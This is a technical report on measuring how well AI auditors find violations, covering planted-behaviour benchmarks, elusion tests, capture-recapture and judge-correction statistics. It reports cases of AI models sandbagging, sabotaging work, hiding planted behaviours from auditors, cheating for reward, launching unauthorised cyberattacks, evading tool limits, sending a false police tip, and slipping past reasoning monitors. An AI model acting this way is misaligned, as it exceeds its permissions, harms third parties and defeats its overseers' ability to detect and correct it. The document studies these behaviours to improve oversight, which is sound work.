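AuditBench, released in February 2026, replaced the single game with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and planted each one in four models, using two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success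 if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of chats in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of questions with the first words of the answer already supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
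| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the researchers trained the models affected success about as much as the choice of tool. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had then been trained to give answers that did not reveal it. The average success rate across tools on these models was 51.3%. The hardest had learned from example conversations, followed by training that also penalised confessions, and the average fell to 22.2%. Auditing with batches of raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models, but on the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only the easiest models would have made the problem look nearly solved, just as using a single generator of invented organisations made some role miners look clearly better than others.

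These success rates are a lenient measure of the auditing agent, which can make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show what the agent would have reported about a model without one. The runs number more than 11,000 but cover only 14 behaviours, and repeating an investigation 16 times does not show how the agent would do on a new behaviour.

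Two studies did include clean models. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave a team of investigators five models, two of which were sandbagging. The model builders had given some of the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. After up to 160 hours of work, the investigators had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three clean models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

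The second study went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and used two harmless versions as controls. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly identified all five within two hours. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and some stated their intentions outright.

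The agent did much worse alone, exposing only one of the three saboteurs in its report and scores. It had noticed most of the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence got lost when it summarised thousands of them. Its recall was therefore high per transcript but only one in three per model. This weakness was visible only because the agent's scores were compared against matched controls. All five models behaved more erratically than the version of Claude that Anthropic sells, so a comparison with that version would have singled out every saboteur.

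The two studies together tested five clean models, and the auditors flagged three of them. Five models are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and Taylor and colleagues say their own results are too limited for this. Kane and colleagues (November 2026) also give no false-positive rate for their new method.

### Weighting recall by type of violation

An overall recall figure depends on which violations the validator chose to plant. Suppose that 40 of the 50 planted violations are simple, such as access left over from an old job, and 10 are subtle, such as access that an engineer has only because one group sits inside another. The auditor finds 38 of the simple ones (95%) and 4 of the subtle ones (40%), which makes 84% in all. If half of the real violations are subtle, the validator has to weight the two rates accordingly:

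recall = (0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 67.5%

The auditor has not changed. The 84% was high because the validator planted four times as many simple violations, which are easier to invent.

Usually nobody knows what share of the real violations is subtle. The auditor's correct flags alone are misleading, because an auditor that misses most subtle violations will flag few of them. The validator can correct for this by dividing the number of correct flags of each type by the recall for that type. Suppose 345 of the invented auditor's 400 correct flags are simple and 55 are subtle.

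| Type | Correct flags | Recall on planted cases | Estimated real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 345 | 95% | 363 |
| Subtle | 55 | 40% | 138 |
| Total | 400 | | 501 |

Subtle violations make up 14% of the correct flags but about 27% of the estimated total. Recall is 400 out of 501, or 80%, which is the auditor's true recall in this example. Weighting subtle violations at 14% instead of 27% would have given 87%.

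This estimate is much less certain than it looks, because it rests on only ten planted subtle violations. The auditor found four of them, so the Wilson interval for its recall on subtle violations is 17% to 69%. At 17%, there would be about 327 subtle violations and overall recall would be 58%. At 69%, there would be about 80 and overall recall would be 90%. Planting 25 cases of each type would have given a more precise estimate for the same effort. If half of the real violations are subtle, and the auditor finds 40% of those and 95% of the others, the margin of error on overall recall would shrink from 15.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

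The mix of planted violations can also determine which of two auditors looks better. On AuditBench, an agent with only ordinary chat was good at finding models that withheld information to protect animals, but poor at finding models that deferred to users who were wrong. Adding summaries from Petri made the agent worse at finding the first kind of model and better at finding the second.

| Agent | Found the animal-welfare behaviour | Found the deference |
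|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 60 of 64 runs | 17 of 64 runs |
| With Petri's summaries | 37 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

If the two behaviours are equally common, the agents have almost the same recall, at 60% and 61%. If four out of five real problems involve deference, the agent with Petri's summaries has a recall of 63%, compared with 40% for the other agent. If four out of five concern animal welfare, its recall is 59%, compared with 80% for the other. A validator should therefore publish recall for each type, so that readers who expect a different mix can weight the results themselves.

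### Violations that nobody knows how to plant

People can plant only the violations that they understand. An organisation may want an AI auditor because it might notice things that its staff would not, but its staff cannot write test cases for those things. Weighting the results does not solve this, because recall cannot be measured for a type of violation that nobody planted. If a fifth of the real violations are of such types, which is itself a guess, and recall on the others is 67.5%, overall recall could be anywhere from 54% to 74%.

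One reply is to have a stronger AI model write the planted violations, since it can disguise them better than the validator could. AuditBench partly did this. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the background stories for the documents and a version of Claude Sonnet acted out the behaviours in the example conversations, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the auditing. But people still chose the 14 behaviours. If the model chose them too, the validator might be unable to confirm that a planted case was a violation unless it had a measurable effect, as with the password in the sandbagging study. This method is also unavailable when the auditor is itself the strongest model.

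Researchers can also plant a cause and let the violations develop from it. In August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* described Hacker-Opus, a model whose training had led it to cheat for higher scores. In simulations of recent incidents, it launched unauthorised cyberattacks, including one on the AI platform Hugging Face to get an answer key. An earlier version that hadn't been through this training never did. Standard behavioural tests showed very little sign of a problem with Hacker-Opus, which is worrying for auditors whose good results come from tests on handwritten behaviours. The researchers still had to think of the cause, though, and other causes may lead to quite different violations.

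Evaluators can avoid inventing faults by using ones that arose naturally and were discovered later. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested AI auditors from three companies on five recordings of AI agents that had already been caught cheating in a pilot study, and reports that all three reliably detected the most obvious cheating. Five cases are too few to estimate recall, but a larger problem is that such a collection contains only faults that somebody managed to find. An auditor may also have an unfair advantage on a well-known incident if its training data included accounts of the incident.

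Kane and colleagues ran into the first of these difficulties when they needed behaviours that a model was known not to have. Their method trains a small, random part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. They expected a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Another group had discovered that behaviour with a large automated search, which found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adjustable parameters in use, the model reached 64% of its full level of false claims about code and 0% of its full level of the other two behaviours. These results agree with the search, but the anger and drug advice count as absent only because the search did not find them. If both methods had the same blind spot, they would still agree.

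A fourth reply is to vary how the violations are made. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the game by Marks and colleagues with the same hidden objective but a different underlying model and partly different training. One technique from the original study, which has the language model continue a description of an AI assistant's odd behaviour, exposed the objective in 11.4% of samples from the original model. Another technique exposed it in 1.2%. Both rates fell to almost zero on the rebuilt model.

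A validator with several generators can measure how much recall varies with the way violations are constructed, and can report the lowest recall as well as the average. Recall on real violations could still be lower than the lowest figure, because all the generators may share an assumption that doesn't hold for real violations. For example, they may all put each violation in a single record, while a real violation may be visible only across several records that each look harmless alone.

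## Estimating recall from unflagged records and overlapping auditors

Planted violations measure recall only on the types that somebody thought to plant. To estimate recall on violations already in the records, a validator can search a sample of the records the auditor did not flag, or compare the auditor's finds with a second auditor's.

### Sampling the unflagged records

Lawyers use the first method in large lawsuits, where software sorts documents into those that may be relevant to the case and those it rejects. They check the software with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the rejected documents and count how many are relevant.

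The invented auditor left 98,800 records unflagged. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of them at random and find no violations. If a share p of the unflagged records contains a violation, the chance that n random checks all come up clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

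p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 1,000 clean checks, up to 0.3% of the unflagged records, or 296, could contain a violation. Recall could then be as low as 400 ÷ 696, or 57%, even if reviewers know for certain which 400 flags are right.

The auditor in the example missed 100 violations, but a sample of 1,000 unflagged records would contain none of them 36% of the time. If reviewers found one violation, they would estimate 99 missed violations and a recall of 80%, which happens to be correct. But finding one is also compatible with about 470 missed violations and a recall of 46%.

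Rarer violations require a larger sample. The table gives the number of unflagged records that would have to be checked, with no violations found, to show a recall of at least 80% for an auditor that correctly flags four-fifths of the organisation's violations.

| Prevalence | Missed violations at 80% recall | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 290 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 2,900 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 26,000 |

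Even a good auditor will often fail to produce 2,900 clean checks. If it had missed only 25 violations instead of 100, its recall would be 94%, but a sample of 2,900 unflagged records would still contain at least one missed violation more than half the time.

A small sample can contain no problems even when the full set contains many. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search those chats for harmful biological content. Leaving aside chats by Anthropic's own teams, Claude flagged 378 transcripts from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers, and 62 others. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in 30 transcripts is compatible with a rate of up to 10%, or nearly 40 of the 378. Reading flagged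 transcripts also could not reveal misuse that Claude missed.

An elusion test assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they notice only half, 1,000 clean checks are consistent with twice as many missed violations, and recall could be as low as 40%. Reviewers can also report violations in harmless records. If they did so for one harmless record in 200, they would report about five in the sample, which would suggest nearly 500 missed violations. A second person should therefore confirm each reported violation.

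Records that nobody can settle weaken the recall estimate even more. If reviewers cannot decide about 10 of the 1,000, those 10 could represent 988 missed violations, which would put recall at 29%. As with uncheckable flags, a larger sample would not help.

The miss rate among unflagged records can look modest even when recall is poor. Zeng and colleagues examined 29 chat messages that neither of their two detectors of abusive users had flagged, and found 4 that the detectors should have caught (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%). But the detectors had flagged only about 5% of all messages. Assuming the 29 are typical of all unflagged messages, recall is about 27% even if every flag was right (95% interval 15% to 49%).

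Recall can be estimated even when no list of real cases exists. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru confirmed 9 of their system's 41 reports of solved or refuted problems. The system also judged 3,815 other pairs of papers and problems. If a random sample of 300 of those pairs had contained no solutions or refutations, the system could have missed at most about 38, and its recall on the pairs it considered would have been at least 19%. The estimate would not cover papers that the system never linked to a problem.

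Violations can also go unnoticed inside records that the auditor did flag. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, found 94% of the planted vulnerabilities in C files that had one each, but only 46% in files that had nine. A validator who counts violations instead of records therefore needs to search some flagged records again.

### Checking suspicious records more often

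Reviewers can find more missed violations by checking the records most likely to contain them. Suppose the invented auditor gives every record a suspicion score, and 8,800 of the unflagged records scored just below the threshold for a flag. These contain 80 of the 100 missed violations, and the other 90,000 unflagged records contain 20. Reviewers check 500 records from each group and find five violations among the suspicious records and none in the other group.

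Each suspicious record in the sample stands for 17.6 records (8,800 ÷ 500), and each of the others stands for 180 (90,000 ÷ 500). The estimate is therefore

(5 × 17.6) + (0 × 180) = 88 missed violations

which gives a recall of 82%. Without the weights, five finds in 1,000 checks would suggest 494 missed violations and a recall of 45%.

This plan reduces the typical error in the estimated number of missed violations from about 99 to about 70, but it raises the worst-case limit. After 500 clean checks, the 90,000 less suspicious records could still contain 540 violations, whereas 1,000 clean checks spread evenly over all the unflagged records would limit the total to 296. The score also comes from the same auditor that missed the violations, so any type of violation it cannot recognise will probably be among the less suspicious records. A score from a different tool may be a better guide.

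### Comparing two auditors' finds

In capture-recapture, biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For AI auditors, each auditor's list of confirmed violations is one catch.

Suppose the invented auditor has 400 confirmed finds, a second auditor has 250, and 200 are on both lists. The first auditor found 200 of the second auditor's 250, or 80%. If it found the same share of all violations, then

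total violations = (400 × 250) ÷ 200 = 500

and its recall is 80%. Nobody has to read the unflagged records at random, which is a great advantage when violations are rare.

The method assumes that the first auditor finds the same share of the second auditor's finds as of all violations. This assumption fails if some violations are easy for both auditors to find and others are hard for both. In the following example, the organisation still has 500 violations and the two auditors still find 400 and 250.

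| | Real violations | First auditor | Second auditor | Both | Formula's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 250 | 250 | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| Hard | 250 | 150 | 50 | 30 | 250 |
| Together | 500 | 400 | 250 | 230 | 435 |

Four-fifths of the violations the second auditor finds are easy, and the first auditor finds every easy violation. The first auditor therefore finds 230 of the second auditor's 250, so its recall looks like 92% instead of 80%. Applying the formula to each type separately gives the right total, but only because the table shows which violations are easy. In practice, a validator can separate types that are visible in the record, such as direct and inherited permissions, but some violations within each type will still be harder to find than others.

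The estimate can be wrong even when its margin of error is small. If the two auditors have 200 finds in common, Chapman's version of the formula, a standard correction for small counts, gives a 95% interval of 478 to 522 violations. If they have 230 in common, the interval is 424 to 445, which is narrower but well below 500.

Auditors' abilities do vary this much by type of problem. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a code scanner sold by Snyk. Claude found 100% of the scanner-reported vulnerabilities that let an attacker tamper with database queries, 50% of those that exposed files outside a permitted folder, and 8% of those that involved missing resource limits. The scanner's findings served as the reference, so these figures measure overlap, not recall. Language models also tend to share errors, so a second language model is probably a poor choice of second auditor.

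Recall looks too low if the auditors specialise in different things. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to count citations with two searches, one for labels and one for names. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. Authors need to cite in only one of the two ways, so a citation found by one search was less likely to be found by the other, and the formula overestimated the total.

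Wrong flags also raise the estimated total. If the validator used all 1,200 of the invented auditor's flags instead of the 400 correct ones, and the overlap stayed at 200, the formula would give 1,500 violations, three times the correct number. In Zeng and colleagues' study, one detector flagged 31,755 messages for abuse and the other 16,484, with 3,240 in common. The formula would give about 161,600 abusive messages from these raw flags, although Zeng and colleagues estimate that only about 13,500 of the flagged messages were abusive. The two detectors also looked for different kinds of abuse.

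The formula should therefore include only confirmed finds, not flags that people cannot check. The resulting recall estimate applies only to violations that people can confirm, and the auditor may do better or worse on the others.

### Experience with software inspections and AI systems

In a software inspection, several people read the same design or code and list its defects. In 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to such lists to estimate how many defects remained. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared several estimators using data from real inspections. With too few inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough, and the estimated totals could be far too low. Briand's group recommended an estimator that allows some defects to be easier to find than others. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, says the method fails when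 inspectors are not independent.

Theodoro also cites two recent uses of this method with AI. Daishiro Hirashima had a language model audit a web application from several perspectives, and treated each perspective as a separate catch to estimate how complete the audit was. Parit Kansal used several AI judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. His intervals were valid, but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

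Theodoro's experiments test the method against a known total, although they count actions missing from logs, not violations. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly killing and restarting the programs that forwarded their log records. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log. Each run had three incomplete records: two activity logs and the system's final state.

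Theodoro combined the two activity logs into one list and compared it with the final state. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. When Theodoro compared the two logs with each other, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. The same outages had struck both logs, so each log contained little of what the other had missed. The final state instead missed actions that later ones had overwritten or undone.

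Even that combination can fail. In simulations, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, although the intervals barely widened. A validator therefore has to judge from the auditors' design whether they miss violations for different reasons. A language model that reads code and a tool that runs it with random inputs would be a more promising pair than two language models with the same instructions.

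The recall estimate also depends on how the validator matches flags. Theodoro's intervals worked well in simulations when each action had an exact identifier. When Theodoro matched actions by their effects, the success rate was 89% in one environment and 40% in another. Matching flags can be similarly difficult because two auditors may describe one fault in different words, or two faults in the same words. The validator therefore needs a rule for deciding when two flags refer to the same violation.

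Adding a third auditor makes it possible to use models in which some pairs of auditors are dependent. These models still require an assumption about the violations that all three missed, and that assumption cannot be tested with the data.

A validator can instead show how the answer changes with the degree of dependence. One measure is the odds ratio, which compares the second auditor's odds of finding a violation that the first auditor found with its odds of finding one that the first auditor missed. If the two are independent, the ratio is 1. In general,

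missed by both = odds ratio × (found by first only × found by second only) ÷ found by both

With 230 finds in common, the first auditor alone found 170 and the second alone found 20.

| Odds ratio | Total violations | First auditor's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 92% |
| 2 | 450 | 89% |
| 5.4 | 500 | 80% |
| 10 | 568 | 70% |

The true ratio in the example is 5.4, which the validator would not know. The two auditors together found 420 distinct confirmed violations, 400 of them found by the first, so the first auditor's recall cannot be higher than 400 ÷ 420, or about 95%, whatever the dependence between the auditors.

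### Later discoveries

Violations that come to light after an audit also set an upper limit on recall. If customers, journalists or a later search reveal 30 violations that the hypothetical auditor missed, its recall is at most 93%. It may have missed many more, because people discover only some violations, usually the most visible ones.

Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised access found three of the four incidents now known, so its recall was at most 75%. The company could then test its newer tools on the known incidents. It found that some of its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the site as simulated.

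On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one July case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site, and the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

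Whether these cases count as misses depends on the earlier search's definition of a violation. In September, Anthropic said its search of 481 million transcripts had found no other incidents "of similar or worse severity". It considers the October cases much less severe, so they do not contradict that statement, but they would lower the measured recall of an audit meant to find every unauthorised action. Anthropic describes the October cases as those "identified to date", so the total may rise.

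The rate at which people find problems can help predict how many remain. A second study called *PROBE*, unrelated to the one on policy compliance, tests whether AI agents can find bugs in 20 open-source projects. Its list contains 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed after the date of the code being tested. The study models the rate of these fixes and estimates that maintainers will have fixed 5,200 to 5,900 bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. The current list would then contain fewer than half of the bugs that are eventually found. It also contains mistakes, since a manual check rejected 12 of 100 entries. Recall measured against such a list mainly shows how well a tool finds the bugs that people discover early.

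An organisation may care less about the number of undiscovered bugs than about the chance of encountering one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates this chance as s ÷ n, where n is the number of times users have encountered a bug and s is the number of different bugs encountered exactly once. If an organisation has logged 200 incidents and 10 bugs appear only once, the chance that the next incident comes from a new bug is about 5%. The estimate is cautious because it is slightly too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3%, compared with a true chance of 27.7%. It assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, and it does not cover harm that nobody notices.

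### Changes in detection effort

Researchers can also estimate how much usually goes undetected by studying cases where scrutiny suddenly increased. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After a scandal at its client Enron in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined these companies closely.

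Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies could not have changed their behaviour in response to the extra scrutiny. Then

share normally detected = rate of revealed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

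For corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors, the rates work out to about 4.9% and 14.4%, which gives a detected share of 34%. For fraud that auditors had helped to expose, the share was 29%. Pooling these two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. Two broader measures gave higher shares, 47% and 52%.

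The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had committed no more fraud than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients had committed more. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. This later check is reassuring but imprecise, because one of its three ratios was still 0.63.

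The second assumption, that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients, is probably false. Other companies also faced more scrutiny after Enron. Both problems would make the normal detection rate look too high, so Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate of undetected fraud as a lower bound. The estimate could instead be too high if nervous new auditors demanded corrections that others would have considered unnecessary. The study counts alleged rather than proven fraud because the cases were settled before a court could establish intent.

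An organisation can run a similar experiment deliberately by reviewing some randomly chosen departments much more thoroughly. If that review finds violations in 1% of records, while the AI auditor's confirmed flags amount to 0.4% of records elsewhere, the auditor's recall is at most about 40%, apart from sampling error. Random selection satisfies the first assumption. The validator can get a better estimate by checking which violations from the thorough review the auditor had also flagged, much as Das and colleagues did when they questioned folder owners. Comparing rates is still useful when the two sets of findings can't be matched, for instance because the auditor never ran on the reviewed departments.

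## Combining a few trusted labels with many AI verdicts

Capture-recapture can only use violations that people have confirmed, which limits the amount of data. Alternatively, a second AI, the judge, can give a verdict on every record while people label a small sample of them, called the calibration set. The validator can compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels on this sample to measure the judge's errors, then correct the judge's total for the other records.

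### Working back from error rates

The share of records that a judge reports is the bottom line of Bayes' rule for precision:

share reported = (recall × prevalence) + ((1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives

share reported = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1)

and therefore

prevalence = (share reported + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

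Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false reports the judge would make if every record were harmless. Dividing by the denominator scales up what is left, mainly to make up for violations the judge misses. Bayes' rule then gives precision as recall × prevalence ÷ share reported.

Suppose the second AI performs exactly like the invented auditor. It reports violations in 1.2% of the 100,000 records, and the validator knows that its recall is 80%. The answer then depends on the AI's specificity.

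| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Estimated violations | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 1.01% | 1,005 | 67% |
| 99.2% | 0.51% | 505 | 34% |
| 99.0% | 0.25% | 253 | 17% |
| 98.8% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The judge's verdicts are the same in every row, but lowering specificity from 99.2% to 98.8% reduces the estimate from 505 violations to none, and any lower specificity would give a negative number. Recall affects the estimate much less. With specificity at 99.2%, raising recall from 60% to 90% lowers the estimated prevalence from 0.68% to 0.45%, while precision stays at about 34%.

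A calibration set of ordinary size cannot measure specificity this precisely. If people label 500 harmless records and the judge wrongly flags four of them, its estimated specificity is 99.2%, with a 95% interval from 98.0% to 99.7%. Estimated prevalence could then be anywhere from zero to 1.1%, and precision from zero to 74%. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 30,000 labelled harmless records, and would give prevalence to within about 0.13 points. If people instead labelled that many randomly chosen records and counted the violations, they would know prevalence to within 0.08 points without using the judge.

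When violations are rare, the validator should therefore not rely on this correction across all records. It is more useful for the auditor's flags, because a third of them are right, so small errors in specificity matter less.

### Correcting the average difference

In the earlier example, people checked a random 150 of the 900 checkable flags and found that 45 (30%) were right. Suppose an AI judge reads all 900. Its verdicts on those 150 compare with the human labels as follows.

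| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Wrong | 14 | 91 | 105 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The judge accepts 270 of the other 750 flags, or 36%. In the calibration set, it accepted 80% of the right flags and 13.3% of the wrong ones, so the Rogan-Gladen estimate is (36% − 13.3%) ÷ (80% − 13.3%) = 34%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects for the judge's average error on the labelled flags instead of using the two error rates separately. The judge accepted 33.3% of those flags and people accepted 30%, so the judge's rate was 3.3 points too high. Subtracting 3.3 points from the judge's 36% acceptance rate gives 32.7%.

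A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

estimate = share right in the labelled set + λ × (share the judge accepts elsewhere − share it accepts in the labelled set)

The second term corrects for chance differences between the samples. The judge accepted a larger share of the 750 flags than of the 150, which suggests that the labelled sample contained slightly too few right flags. The weight λ sets how much of this correction to apply. At zero, the judge's verdicts have no effect, and at one, the formula is almost the same as ordinary PPI. The best weight depends on how well the verdicts separate right flags from wrong ones. Here 72% of the accepted flags and 9% of the rejected ones were right, which makes λ about 0.53 and the estimate 31.4%.

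| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 30.0% | 7.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 34.0% | 10.2 points |
| PPI | 32.7% | 7.1 points |
| PPI++ | 31.4% | 5.9 points |

With PPI++, the 150 labels give an estimate about as precise as 230 labels would give alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one based only on the 150 labels, even though it uses 750 additional AI verdicts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a review of these methods, explains that PPI gives valid intervals even when the judge is poor, and that with large samples PPI++ is never less precise than using the labels alone.

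### Which correction to use

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ranking holds generally. If the labelled set is a random sample and the samples are large, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

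Another test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. It covered three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each. A random 10% of the votes served as labels, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judged the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan-Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 points out of a possible 100, so they ruled out very little. The judges' uncorrected scores were worse still, because in several cases their narrow intervals never contained the true rate.

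Rogan-Gladen's one advantage is that it remains valid when the labelled set has a different mix of right and wrong cases from the rest, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues for it on this basis. Suppose people had labelled whichever flags were available, and 60% of those were right. With the judge's error rates unchanged, Rogan-Gladen would still give 34%, but PPI would give 43% and PPI++ about 51%. A validator with a random sample should therefore use PPI++, and one who has only a collection of known violations and known harmless records needs Rogan-Gladen.

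Lee and colleagues, whose study first appeared in November 2025, also derived an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both the verdicts and the labels. They simulated a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. Over 10,000 repetitions of each setting, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena votes for six models, the intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

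The intervals become narrower if the validator divides the labels well between the two kinds of case. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten of each kind to estimate both error rates roughly, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For a judge like the invented auditor, a formula from Choi and colleagues gives a best ratio of about 44 harmless records for each violation. A random sample would contain 199 for each violation, so the validator would have to add violations from elsewhere, such as planted ones.

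With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the true ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits this problem by estimating prevalence, recall and false-positive rate together. It finds the combination that makes the observed labels and verdicts most likely, considering only error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. For the judge that accepted 36 of 45 correct flags, that range would be roughly 72% to 85%.

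The range is a 75% interval, so it will sometimes exclude the true rate and bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this in exchange for less random error. Their method's mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but even a 30% reduction in mean squared error shrinks the typical error by only about 16%.

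### Reusing a calibration set

A validator who has measured a judge's error rates on one auditor's flags may want to reuse those rates for another auditor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this kind of reuse with two AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Other AI models judged the answers, and the benchmark's answer key supplied the correct ones.

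On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge and one shared set of error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. The correction therefore increased the error, and its interval excluded the true difference.

This happened because the judge's ability differed between the two models. Fiedler measures ability with Youden's J, which is recall + specificity − 1. It is zero for a judge that guesses and one for a perfect judge. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so when J is small, any mismatch in error rates becomes a much larger error in the result. Using a separate calibration set for each model removed the confident error,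 but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate sets correctly put Gemma ahead, although by 15 points instead of 5.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with its interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share a calibration set, but one that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

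A high J doesn't guarantee a stable correction when violations are rare, either. The hypothetical auditor's J is 0.79, far higher than either judge's in Fiedler's study on these questions, but its correction is unstable because the numerator is a small difference between two small numbers.

### How many labels a judge can save

However many verdicts the judge gives, a set of labels can be worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example with 900 flags, ρ² is 0.42, so 150 labels could never be worth more than about 259 labels.

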